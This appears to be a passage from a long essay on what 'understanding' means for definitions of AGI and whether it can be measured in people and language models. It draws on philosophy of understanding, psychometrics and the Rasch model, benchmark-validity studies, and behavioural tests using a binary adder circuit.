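The philosopher Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2016), asks what separates a person who understands why something is so from one who has merely heard the reason and believes it. Her answer is a group of abilities. People who understand why something is so can, in suitable circumstances:

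- follow somebody else's explanation of it
- explain it in their own words
- draw the conclusion from the reason
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reason is different
- supply the reason when given the conclusion
- supply the right reason in a similar case.

In the exam question, the second fraction is 2/4 because one red ball has already left the bag. Someone who understands this can work out that if the first ball is put back, the second fraction stays at 3/5 and the answer becomes 9/25. Told that the answer to some version of the question was 9/25, they can also work backwards and suggest that the first ball was put back.

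The philosopher of science Henk de Regt instead emphasises the ability to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Scientists who can do this find the theory intelligible, in his view. Anyone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving molecules, for example, can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure. A comparable question about the bag is whether adding ten more red balls would make drawing two reds more likely. This criterion is harder to apply to a program, since everything a program does is calculation of some kind. A tester would need to decide which calculations count as shortcuts and which count as working out the answer in full.

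All these abilities come in degrees, since a person can have some and lack others, or have them only over a narrow range of cases. Suppose the student and the program both explain the original question well, and testers then give them ten altered versions. The student gets nine right. The program gets six right and misses the other four because it keeps using a fraction that fits only the original wording. By Hills' standard, the student understands why the answer is correct, and the program partly understands why.

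The program's good explanations should count for less than a person's would. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, list concise explanation as one sign of understanding, along with accurate prediction, success on hard cases, sensible answers to what-if questions and errors that follow a pattern. They think these signs are informative because people, at least, find it hard to show them consistently without a mental model of the subject. But a language model may have seen thousands of explanations of drawing balls from a bag, so it could produce another one without being able to do much else on Hills' list. Altered problems are a better test of the program because it is less likely to have seen them.

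The account has the opposite problem with people who understand more than they can say. A chess grandmaster may see at once that a position is bad for Black but struggle to explain why. Hills could reply that her account is about understanding why something is true, and that a grandmaster may understand chess without understanding why this position is bad. If so, anyone who includes understanding in a definition of AGI has to say which kind they mean.

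### Having a compact model

Daniel Wilkenfeld's "Understanding as compression" (2019) starts from the idea that someone who understands a subject doesn't need to store every fact about it separately. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise his view, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation and a process for using it to generate useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description.

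Information theory provides a way to make this precise. Let D be some data, M a model of it and L the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(D|M) is the length of whatever still has to be stored once the model is available, such as exceptions to its rules. Suppose that D is the answers to 1,000 questions about balls in bags and that each answer takes 10 bits, for a total of 10,000. A general rule might take 500 bits and leave no exceptions. A collection of 100 rules of thumb might take 5,000 bits and leave 2,000 bits of corrections, which makes 7,000. Both compress the answers, but the general rule does so far more.

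Understanding must involve more than compression, though. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets over many years, and Johannes Kepler reduced the records to three laws of planetary motion. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who copies the same records into shorthand. The copy is also shorter than the original, but nobody can use it to predict where Venus will be next month, because it relies on regularities in how Brahe wrote rather than the regularities Kepler found in how planets move.

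They make a similar point about programs that create .zip files. Such a program finds repeated strings and frequent symbols, so it detects some of a text's structure but not what the text is about. It is therefore useful to ask which structure a compressed description captures.

The shortest set of basic terms isn't always the best either. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the rest from a single operation that means "not both", written ↑. This leaves only one symbol to learn, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and ordinary arguments become very hard to follow. In the formula above, L(M) has gone down and L(D|M) has gone up. The discovery that one operation is enough is still an advance for someone studying logic itself, so how much a compression contributes to understanding depends on the subject and the task.

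Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding as having a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a subject and helps to predict and compress data about it. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compact, more accurate and applicable to more data. Compression results from having such a model and is not itself understanding.

They conclude that understanding "cannot be read off from predictive success alone", because one also has to know which regularities a system relies on. This argument is convincing for any finite set of tests, but wider testing can still provide evidence about those regularities, as with the doctor's medical model.

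A further definition is designed for neural networks. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls his version "systematic understanding" and gives four conditions for it:

- The system contains an internal model of some aspect of its subject, good enough for the purpose.
- The model tracks the property in question without memorising it.
- There are stable links, which he calls bridge principles, between parts of the model and parts of the subject. One example is the convention that a certain input stands for the number 5.
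- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Thórisson and Bieger give a similar account, in which understanding depends on good causal models, although Freeborn doesn't require the model to be causal.

Freeborn suggests testing for memorisation by changing features of the situation that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph, and checking that the prediction stays roughly the same. A system that relied on accidental patterns in its training data will tend to fail. The tester has to decide which features shouldn't matter, and Freeborn accepts that the choice depends on what one is interested in.

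One of his experiments shows how a system can move from memorising to generalising. He trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. He used 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect, and only that score showed the change.

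A network trained on planetary orbits did less well. When it learned to predict a planet's position in the sky directly from the date, it learned real cycles but no general model of orbits. It did better when Freeborn made it use the quantities astronomers use to describe an ellipse. He acknowledges that this built the right variables into the system, which makes it harder to tell how much of the understanding came from the network.

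From cases like these, Freeborn proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often have some real understanding, but that it tends to consist of many local regularities, each reliable in its own area, instead of a few principles that cover everything. Training rewards correct answers, so once a set of local regularities produces them well enough, there is little pressure to replace it. He cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that the language models they examined did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising the answers or following the general rule.

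The hypothesis would explain how one system can do impressively on a hard problem and then fail on an easy one. But it rests on four small examples and a selection of other people's results, and Freeborn deliberately leaves a full treatment of language models for later. He also thinks that much human understanding is a patchwork, including whatever allows a physicist to catch a ball. Fractured understanding therefore wouldn't by itself disqualify a system from being AGI, unless the definition held machines to a higher standard than people.

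In the probability example, the program's four mistakes on altered questions suggest that it relies on a patchwork, while the student's nine correct answers suggest a general rule. Both conclusions are provisional, though more altered questions would strengthen them, and so might inspecting the program's internal mechanisms, which Queloz and Beckmann have studied in separate work.

The compact-model account works least well for subjects in which prediction is difficult. A historian of the First World War may understand very well why it broke out and still be unable to predict the next war. Queloz and Beckmann reply that historians use compact models, such as patterns of political pressure and human motivation, and that these support some what-if reasoning. But if depth of understanding depends on accuracy and compactness, the historian would understand the war less deeply than a student who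 has learned Kepler's laws understands planetary motion, which seems wrong.

### Connecting words to the world

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between the observable forms of language, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They define understanding an expression as recovering that intention from it.

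Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it can predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the person at the other end writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

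John Searle's Chinese room is also about manipulating symbols without understanding them, but the octopus story includes a prediction about performance, which makes it more useful for testing and easier to refute. Language models now give sensible advice in response to requests like the one about the bear. Defenders of the argument can correctly point out that these models learned from far more text than two people's messages, including plenty about bears, and that many also learned from images. But this means that failure in an emergency isn't a dependable sign that a system lacks a connection to the world.

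A more basic reply is that words can have meaning without such a connection. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022) that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. People understand words for things they have never encountered and for things that don't exist. If a language model's internal states are related to each other in the right way, the model may have captured an important part of what the words mean. Similarly, Newell says in *Knowledge Level* that what a data structure in a computer represents depends on all the procedures that process it.

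Freeborn recommends asking separately whether a language model understands the structure of a language and whether this gives it any understanding of the world the language describes. Different evidence bears on each question. For the second, one would look for internal variables that reliably track facts outside the text, such as where things are or what causes what.

On Bender and Koller's view, the student understands the exam question because she has handled bags and balls, and the program doesn't because it has only read about them. Their argument doesn't allow for degrees of understanding in a system that learned from text alone, but one could count how many words a robot with a camera can match to objects.

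Probability is a difficult case for the view. The student can point to a red ball, but not to a chance of 3/10. Her understanding of that number seems to consist largely of abilities, such as comparing it with other chances or predicting roughly how many of 1,000 draws will produce two reds, and the program has many of these abilities too.

### Conscious grasp

Some philosophers hold that understanding something requires consciously grasping it. David Bourget defended a view of this kind in "The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding" (2017). He considers a person who has never been able to see colour but correctly believes that ripe tomatoes are red. Bourget thinks this person believes the proposition without fully grasping it. He argues that conscious experience explains the difference between merely believing a proposition and fully grasping it better than the inferences a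 person can draw do.

Linda Zagzebski makes the related claim that "conscious transparency is a criterion for understanding". In her view, it may be possible to know something without knowing that one knows it, but nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it. Grimm (2006) quotes this claim in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* and disputes it, arguing that people can be wrong about whether they understand.

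Psychological evidence supports his view. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out step by step how the devices work, the participants gave themselves lower ratings, so their earlier sense of understanding had been partly an illusion. This counts against using the feeling of understanding as a measurement, but it doesn't refute Bourget, since a conscious grasp could be necessary even if the feeling of having one is unreliable.

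It is unclear what else one could observe. The student says the answer suddenly made sense to her, and most people would believe her because of what Turing called the polite convention that everyone thinks. The program can produce the same sentence, but it has learned from text in which people describe such moments, so the sentence is poor evidence that anything similar happened to it. Conscious clarity may well come in degrees, but nobody has a way to compare the student's with a program's.

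Confident mistakes are also a problem for this view. A mathematician may experience perfect clarity about a proof that turns out to contain an error. If that experience were sufficient for understanding, she could have understood why a false theorem was true. A defender can reply that understanding requires both the experience and getting things right, but then only the second requirement can be tested.

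### Which meanings lead to a test

The table shows the verdicts for the student and the program, who did equally well in the exam.

| Meaning | What to observe | Degrees? | Student | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using knowledge whenever it applies | Use of probability when nobody mentions it | Yes | Partly (6 of 10) | Mostly (9 of 10) |
| Being able to explain and infer | Explanations and altered questions | Yes | Yes (9 of 10) | Partly (6 of 10) |
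| Having a compact model | Stability under irrelevant changes, pattern of errors, internal mechanisms | Yes | Probably | Probably a patchwork |
| Connecting words to the world | Links between words and things outside language | Not for a system that learned only from text | Yes | No |
| Conscious grasp | Nothing agreed | Perhaps | Presumably | Unknown |

Defining understanding as using knowledge or as being able to infer leads to direct predictions about behaviour, though either definition could have failed to do so. Defining it as having a compact model also leads to predictions. A system with a general rule for drawing balls should still answer correctly if marbles replace the balls, and should change its answer if the first ball is put back before the second draw. Its errors should follow a pattern. The definition also predicts something about the system's insides, which shouldn't need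 more storage for every extra question it learns to answer.

The requirement that words connect to the world could mean two things. If it means that systems without the connection will fail at certain tasks, it is testable, and the request for help with the bear was an early attempt at a test. If it means that a system trained only on text doesn't understand, however well it performs, its training history alone rules out understanding and testing it is pointless.

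There is no agreed prediction that would distinguish a system with conscious grasp from an equally competent one without it. An accepted theory of consciousness might provide one by specifying what to look for inside the machine. Until then, a definition of AGI that required conscious grasp couldn't settle any disputed case.

Sloman (1985) argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that disputes about whether machines can *really* understand are merely about definitions. He thought that even computers without AI programs show a significant part of human understanding, and that only an ethical question remains. He seems partly right, since switching between the five meanings changed the verdicts on the student and the program but not what either of them did. But anyone defining AGI has to choose a definition of understanding, and some are more useful than others.

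The best candidates for that purpose are being able to explain and infer, and having a compact model. Both can separate systems with the same exam score, and a machine could pass or fail either one. They also overlap, because a system with a compact model should cope well with altered questions. The abilities Hills describes are easier to test, while a compact model explains why a system that has coped with altered questions so far should cope with the next one.

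## Whether understanding can have a scale

On the ten altered probability questions, the student got nine right and the program got six. It's hard to say what it would mean for the student to understand probability one and a half times as well. Many people conclude that understanding can't be measured at all, since they think one person can understand a subject better than another, but not by any particular amount. Whether this disqualifies understanding as a criterion for AGI depends on what the numbers would be used for.

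### Classifying, ranking and measuring

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale:

- A nominal scale sorts things into groups. Its numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.
- An ordinal scale ranks things, like finishing positions in a race, but doesn't show how far apart they are.
- An interval scale has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. Celsius is an example.
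- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" means something. Length is an example.

*Measurement and Measurement Theory* explains that ratios between values on an interval scale are meaningless because they depend on which scale is used. For example, a temperature of 90°F is twice 45°F in Fahrenheit degrees, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2° and 7.2°, a ratio of more than four.

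On an ordinal scale, the choice of numbers for the levels can change which system has the higher average. Suppose a tester grades understanding from level 1 to level 4. System A reaches level 3 in both physics and history, while system B reaches level 1 in physics and level 4 in history. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the levels are only ranks, the tester could just as well call the top level 10 instead of 4, since the order stays the same. B's average would then be 5.5, higher than A's, although neither system has changed.

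A definition of AGI could use any of these scales. The criterion "the system understands what it is doing" needs only a classification. "It understands as well as the median adult" needs a ranking that includes both machines and people. "It is halfway to human understanding" needs at least an interval scale and a fixed starting point.

### Why one test can't define a construct

The quickest way to get a scale is to define understanding operationally, by a single test. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave this approach a philosophical basis in the 1920s with his operationalism, which IEEE's *Measurement Theory* describes as identifying the meaning of a quantity with the operations used to measure it.

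Operationalism settles every dispute over the probability exam by defining understanding probability as getting a high score on its 20 questions. But under that definition, anyone who got full marks by reading leaked answers would understand probability perfectly. A second exam with different questions would measure a different attribute, even if it ranked the students in the same order. Nobody could improve the first exam either, because any change would replace the attribute it measured.

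The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as extreme and outmoded. Bridgman later stopped claiming that it was a complete theory of meaning, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. It is still good to ask people how they would test for a concept, as long as they don't treat a single test as the concept's whole meaning.

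Stevens made it even easier to claim a measurement by defining measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Shalizi points out in *Measurement in Psychology*, a review of a book by the psychologist Joel Michell, that social security numbers would then count as measurements of people.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl offered psychologists an alternative in 1955. They described a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Its meaning comes from a network of expected relations with other things. If understanding probability is a real attribute, people who score well on one exam should also do well on a differently worded one, and they should make better decisions about medical test results. Teaching should raise their scores, which should depend much less on how fast they read. If any of these expectations fails,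 something is wrong with the test or the theory behind it. A test has construct validity to the degree that it passes checks like these.

Correlations alone can mislead, however. In a primary school, shoe size predicts reading scores quite well, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. "The Concept of Validity" (Denny Borsboom and colleagues, 2004) proposes a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Shoe size is not a valid test of reading ability under this definition, because reading ability doesn't affect the size of children's feet.

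This causal definition suits the question about machines well. Suppose an exam on probability is valid for students because their grasp of the subject produces their answers. If a language model gets the same answers from a shortcut in the wording, the exam isn't valid for the model. Testers therefore have to establish validity separately for each kind of test taker. The definition also makes their task harder, because they need some account of how understanding leads to a correct answer.

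### Building a scale from right and wrong answers

Psychologists who build scales from test answers often start with a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives the probability P that a person answers a question correctly:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and e is a constant of about 2.718. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so a question's difficulty is the level of ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right.

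A student with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, because θ − b is 0. Her chance rises to 2.718/3.718, or 73%, on a question of difficulty 0 and falls to 27% on one of difficulty 2. A classmate with an ability of 0 has chances of 50%, 27% and 12% on the questions of difficulty 0, 1 and 2.

The percentages shrink unevenly, but the first student's odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are about 2.7 times her classmate's on every question. The scale has equal steps in the sense that this ratio is constant, though its zero is still a convention, as in Celsius.

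Testers can't observe ability or difficulty directly, so they infer both from the answers. One method compares two questions by looking only at people who got exactly one of them right. According to the model, the share of these people who got the easier question right depends only on the gap between the two difficulties, because each person's ability cancels out. If 73 out of 100 such people got question 1 right and the other 27 got question 2 right, question 2 is harder by one unit.

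Testers can check this by repeating the comparison separately for strong and weak students. The split should be about 73 to 27 in both groups. If it were 73 to 27 among the strong students but 40 to 60 among the weak ones, no single pair of difficulties could describe the two questions, and the model would fail.

### Michell's objection

A set of answers can pass these checks without showing that ability is a quantity. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that measurement involves the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative and the practical task of building a procedure to estimate how much of it there is. He thinks psychologists went straight to the practical task.

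The levels of a quantity can be added together, so the gap between 2 cm and 4 cm is twice the gap between 1 cm and 2 cm. A ranking gives only the order. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) criticizes psychologists for treating abilities as quantities without seriously testing whether they are, and for never explaining in their theories what would make one question need exactly twice the ability of another. Michell calls the field pathological because it doesn't acknowledge these omissions.

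Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that researchers do test this assumption, together with the others, whenever they check whether a model like Rasch's fits the data. Michell doesn't find a good fit convincing, because test makers usually throw out questions that fit badly. He says that by discarding enough questions, they could make a test that fits almost any model.

Michell (2004) also describes a paradox. If the testers removed every source of luck and distraction, each student would get a question right whenever her ability was at least equal to its difficulty, and wrong otherwise. Such perfect data would show who was ahead of whom but not by how much, so better testing conditions would have destroyed the equal steps. He concludes that claims to measure abilities with these models rest entirely on an assumption about how errors are distributed.

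The paradox is persuasive about what can be learned from answers alone, but it doesn't show that ability isn't a quantity. The gaps might exist even if noiseless right-or-wrong answers couldn't reveal them. Michell suggests checking more directly by comparing a stronger student on a harder question with a weaker student on an easier one. Ranking the students and the questions doesn't settle which student is more likely to succeed, so a consistent pattern across many such comparisons would be evidence that ability is a quantity.

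In later work, Michell argued that mental abilities probably aren't quantities. Larroulet Philippi sets out the argument in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*. To move from easy mathematics questions to moderate ones, a student has to learn a different kind of thing than she does to move from moderate questions to hard ones. In probability, the earlier step might be learning to count the possible outcomes, and the later one learning how one event changes the chance of another. If these steps have no common unit, it makes no sense to ask which is bigger.

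Larroulet Philippi replies that if an ability is just a collection of different skills, it may not even support a ranking. One student may have learned to count outcomes but not to update a probability, and another the reverse. Each has a skill the other lacks, so neither is ahead. But many psychologists treat ability as a theoretical attribute that produces the skills. A single cause that varies in amount can have different effects, so the variety of skills doesn't settle whether the attribute is a quantity.

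### How temperature got its scale

Optimists about measuring mental attributes often point to temperature, which people could once only rank, too. Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instruments called thermoscopes showed that one thing was hotter than another but had no numbers. Instrument makers then marked the height of the liquid inside at two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal parts.

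This assumed that the liquid expanded evenly as it got hotter. But different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer marked at the same fixed points read only about 44. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, the investigators needed to know the true temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer they could trust.

They escaped from the circle gradually. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass didn't always agree, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. Later the theory of heat gave physicists a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance, and they used it to correct their instruments. Better instruments had helped them build that theory. Physicists were measuring temperature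 before anyone had proved that it was a quantity.

Larroulet Philippi describes quantification as a long-term bet, in which researchers assume that an attribute is a quantity and see whether the assumption helps them make successful predictions. He concludes that Michell hasn't shown the bet to be hopeless for mental attributes. But he says that scientists currently lack the detailed quantitative theories that would justify treating most of these attributes as quantities. Michell warned that success in quantifying temperature doesn't mean that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity.

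The history of temperature measurement is a good answer to the claim that understanding can never have a scale, but it doesn't justify reporting now that a machine has 57% of a person's understanding. Physicists could also compare two thermometers by putting them in the same bath of water. Testers of understanding have no similar way to ensure that a person and a language model have the same amount of understanding.

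### When people and models find different questions hard

A more immediate problem affects even rankings. The Rasch model gives each question one difficulty for all test takers, so the order of the questions from easiest to hardest must be the same for everyone. The general requirement is called invariance, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes as the instrument working the same way whoever or whatever it is applied to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) defines it for two groups as the requirement that members with the same level of an attribute have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

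Suppose an exam has ten everyday questions, which are wordy stories with irrelevant details, and ten textbook questions, which require little-known formulas. In this invented example, the everyday questions have a difficulty of −1 for people and the textbook questions have a difficulty of 1. For a certain family of language models, the difficulties are reversed.

A person with an ability of 0 on the human scale has a 73% chance of answering each everyday question correctly and a 27% chance on each textbook question, so her expected score on ten of each is 7.3 + 2.7 = 10. For a model with an ability of 0 on its own scale, the chances are reversed, and its expected score is 2.7 + 7.3 = 10. The same total therefore predicts different results on each kind of question. A teacher who knew only that the model got 10 would expect it to do well on everyday questions, but it would get most of them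 wrong.

Changing the mixture of questions also changes who wins:

| Exam | Person's expected score | Model's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday, 10 textbook | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 everyday, 5 textbook | 12.3 | 7.7 |
| 5 everyday, 15 textbook | 7.7 | 12.3 |

Whoever chooses the mixture therefore decides whether the model is above or below human level. Real benchmarks involve this choice too. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though nobody has shown that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

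In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested how closely the order of difficulty for language models matches the order for people. They gave 18 openly available models more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions in reading, American history and economics. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to the correct answer with the share of students who had got it right. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlations were highest for reading questions for intermediate learners of English, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. In a further analysis, some models had negative correlations on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, meaning that they tended to give the correct answer a higher probability on questions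 that children found harder. Larger models weren't clearly closer to the human pattern.

Other comparisons point to a partly shared order:

- *RIDE* (2025) compared a human-based difficulty rating for 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models. The correlation was −0.52, so models did tend to do worse on the questions rated harder, but with many exceptions.
- *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language.
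- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty from models' answers and found little or no positive correlation with human measures in most of its datasets.

The best evidence for a shared order comes from sentence comprehension. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong interpretation before the end. A standard example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." The six versions of the task had much the same order of difficulty for all the models as for people, and larger models also came closer to people on individual questions. Invariance may therefore hold for some narrow abilities and fail for others, so testers have to check it case by case.

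Most of these studies compare orders of difficulty, which is less demanding than a full test of invariance. Researchers have run fuller tests on personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers lacked the structure of human answers. This shows that a test that works for people can fail for models, but not that a test of understanding would, since the questionnaires measure personality.

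Models don't always form one group either, because a question that is hard for them in English may be fairly easy in another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated how difficult the same benchmark questions were for language models in different languages. With a statistical model closely related to the Rasch model, the difficulty estimates had an average correlation between languages of about 0.48 for one benchmark and 0.47 for the other.

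Newer models may change these results. But if a model gets every question right, testers cannot compare which questions are harder for it with which are harder for people. They would have to write harder questions to tell whether the scale means the same thing for the model. The next section covers the "potemkin" study, which addresses the related question of whether models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

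One way around the problem is to grade a question's difficulty by what it demands rather than by who gets it right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 guides for grading demands such as comprehension, logical reasoning or knowledge of a field. Each guide gives examples for levels from 0 to 5 and above. They used a language model to grade 16,108 questions and then tested 15 language models on them. One would expect a system that can handle reasoning only up to level 2 to fail a question that needs level 4, however well other systems do.

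The grades predicted success on individual questions better than the methods Zhou and colleagues compared them with, especially on new benchmarks. This is evidence that the levels capture something that affects the models' performance, even though people wrote the guides. Volume has a separate grade, because ten simple additions in one question are harder to get entirely right than one addition but don't need a deeper grasp of arithmetic. Michell could still ask whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as big as the step from 3 to 4, but the answer may not matter much for predicting which questions a system will fail.

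### What benchmark makers check

Current benchmarks often lack evidence much simpler than this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading AI conferences, filtered them by keyword and with help from a language model, and had 29 experts examine those that remained.

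Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the articles had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared the models with people.

These figures describe only what the articles reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if its article didn't show it. The sample ends in 2024, and coding the articles required judgment. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately well. Even so, the gap is too large to blame on a few difficult cases. If almost half of benchmark papers offer no evidence that their test measures what they claim, it would be unfair to dismiss tests of understanding for lacking such evidence.

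Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test designed for people can lose its validity when given to machines. The writers of a mathematics competition that bans calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability precisely, test its parts separately and include reworded versions of each question.

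Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, go further and propose a general method. Social scientists have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach and colleagues borrow a framework from political science with four levels, which would apply to understanding like this:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by "understanding", including conscious grasp and a connection between words and the world.
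2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition that says what to observe. Hills' list of abilities could be the starting point, with the number of altered questions a system answers correctly as one of the things to count.
3. The measurement instruments are the actual questions, instructions and scoring rules.
4. The measurements are the results, such as the program's six out of ten.

Wallach and colleagues want people to debate the definition separately from the test. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness disagrees with the definition chosen at the second level, and better questions won't change her mind. Someone who suspects the program had seen the questions before is criticising the test and may accept the definition. In arguments about machine understanding, people often present one kind of objection as if it were the other.

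The framework also lets people who aren't engineers take part, since they can argue about what "understanding" should mean without knowing how to build a benchmark. But two groups could follow every step carefully and still disagree about the meaning, ending up with valid tests of different things. They would at least know that their results didn't contradict each other.

### Is understanding worse off than intelligence?

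The measurement problem is arguably not specific to understanding. Michell's objection applies to mental abilities in general, and mathematical ability is one of his examples. If nobody has shown that mathematical ability is a quantity, nobody has shown it for intelligence either. The ten-domain AGI score adds points for mathematics to points for memory, which assumes that they are worth the same. A definition that only required a system to understand, yes or no, would need much weaker assumptions about measurement than that total does. All of these criteria still face the problem of invariance, which is whether a test measures the same thing in people and machines, because any claim to have reached human level has to compare the two on the same test.

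The opposing argument is that people who define AGI by competence can count completed tasks. A system either completes a task or it doesn't, so "it completed 950 of these 1,000 tasks" reports a real quantity, whatever one thinks of mental abilities. Legg and Hutter's formula likewise adds up rewards. A count isn't enough for someone who requires understanding, because the requirement is meant to distinguish systems with equal counts, such as one that relies on a rule and one that relies on a lookup table. At least one meaning of understanding, conscious grasp, also has no agreed test that could produce numbers.

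Counting completed tasks is an advantage for a contract that lists 1,000 tasks and pays for each one. It is less of an advantage for a definition of AGI, which also has to cover tasks that nobody has set. Anyone who takes 950 out of 1,000 as a sign of general ability is inferring a construct from a test, so the usual questions about validity apply. Understanding is harder to measure than intelligence if it means conscious grasp, but it doesn't seem to be if it means being able to explain and infer.

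Defining understanding as having a compact model may have one advantage. The definition uses the length of a description in bits, and such lengths have a true zero and can be added. That doesn't make bits units of understanding, just as the height of mercury in a tube didn't automatically measure temperature. The length also depends on the language used, and researchers would need a theory connecting it to what a system can explain and infer. But it gives them a quantity to start from, which Michell says most psychological theories lack.

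Testers may be able to set a criterion for AGI before that theory exists. In the example of the everyday and textbook questions, they could replace the total score with a separate threshold for each type, set at the score an average person gets. The model would pass on the textbook questions and fail on the everyday ones, whatever the proportion of each type. Such thresholds can be used even if understanding isn't a quantity and people and models find different types of question hard. Someone would still have to decide which types to include, and check that the model's correct answers come from the ability the questions are meant to test.

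## Testing for understanding through behaviour

Correct answers are evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would get the questions wrong. In their 2016 paper "About Understanding", the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson and his colleagues tried to work out what such questions should be about. They define understanding as having accurate models of a phenomenon's relations, both internal, such as the way an engine's pistons turn its crankshaft, and external, such as the way the engine moves the car. A mechanic who has only seen engines on a workbench may know the internal relations but not the external ones, while most drivers know the external relations but not the internal ones.

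In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson (2017) turned this definition into four kinds of test: prediction, goal achievement, explanation and (re)creation. They doubt that a system could be generally intelligent without understanding. They argue that memorised facts and correlations may be enough for a task that never changes, but a system that doesn't know why its knowledge held in old situations has no systematic way to adapt it to new ones. If they are right, a lack of understanding should eventually show up in behaviour, and the tester's job is to expose it early.

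### Four tests of one circuit

Their running example is a full binary adder, a small circuit that adds three binary digits, A, B and C. Its two outputs, Y and X, are the left and right digits of the total in binary. If A and B are 1 and C is 0, the total is two, which is 10 in binary, so Y is 1 and X is 0.

The circuit computes X with two XOR gates, components that output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1. One gate compares A with B, and the final gate compares the result with C. Bieger and Thórisson put delays into the circuit so that timing matters. Suppose C's signal takes three seconds to reach the final gate, the signal from A and B arrives immediately, and the final gate's output takes two seconds to reach X.

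A test of prediction can run in several directions:

- Forwards: all three inputs have been 0 for a minute, and then C switches to 1 and stays there. X should change to 1 five seconds later.
- Backwards: the inputs have been steady for a minute and the outputs read 10. Two of the three inputs must be 1, but nobody can tell which two, so a good answer lists all three possibilities.
- Backwards and then forwards: the inputs are steady, Y is 0 and C is 1. The total must be below two, so A and B are both 0, and X is therefore 1.

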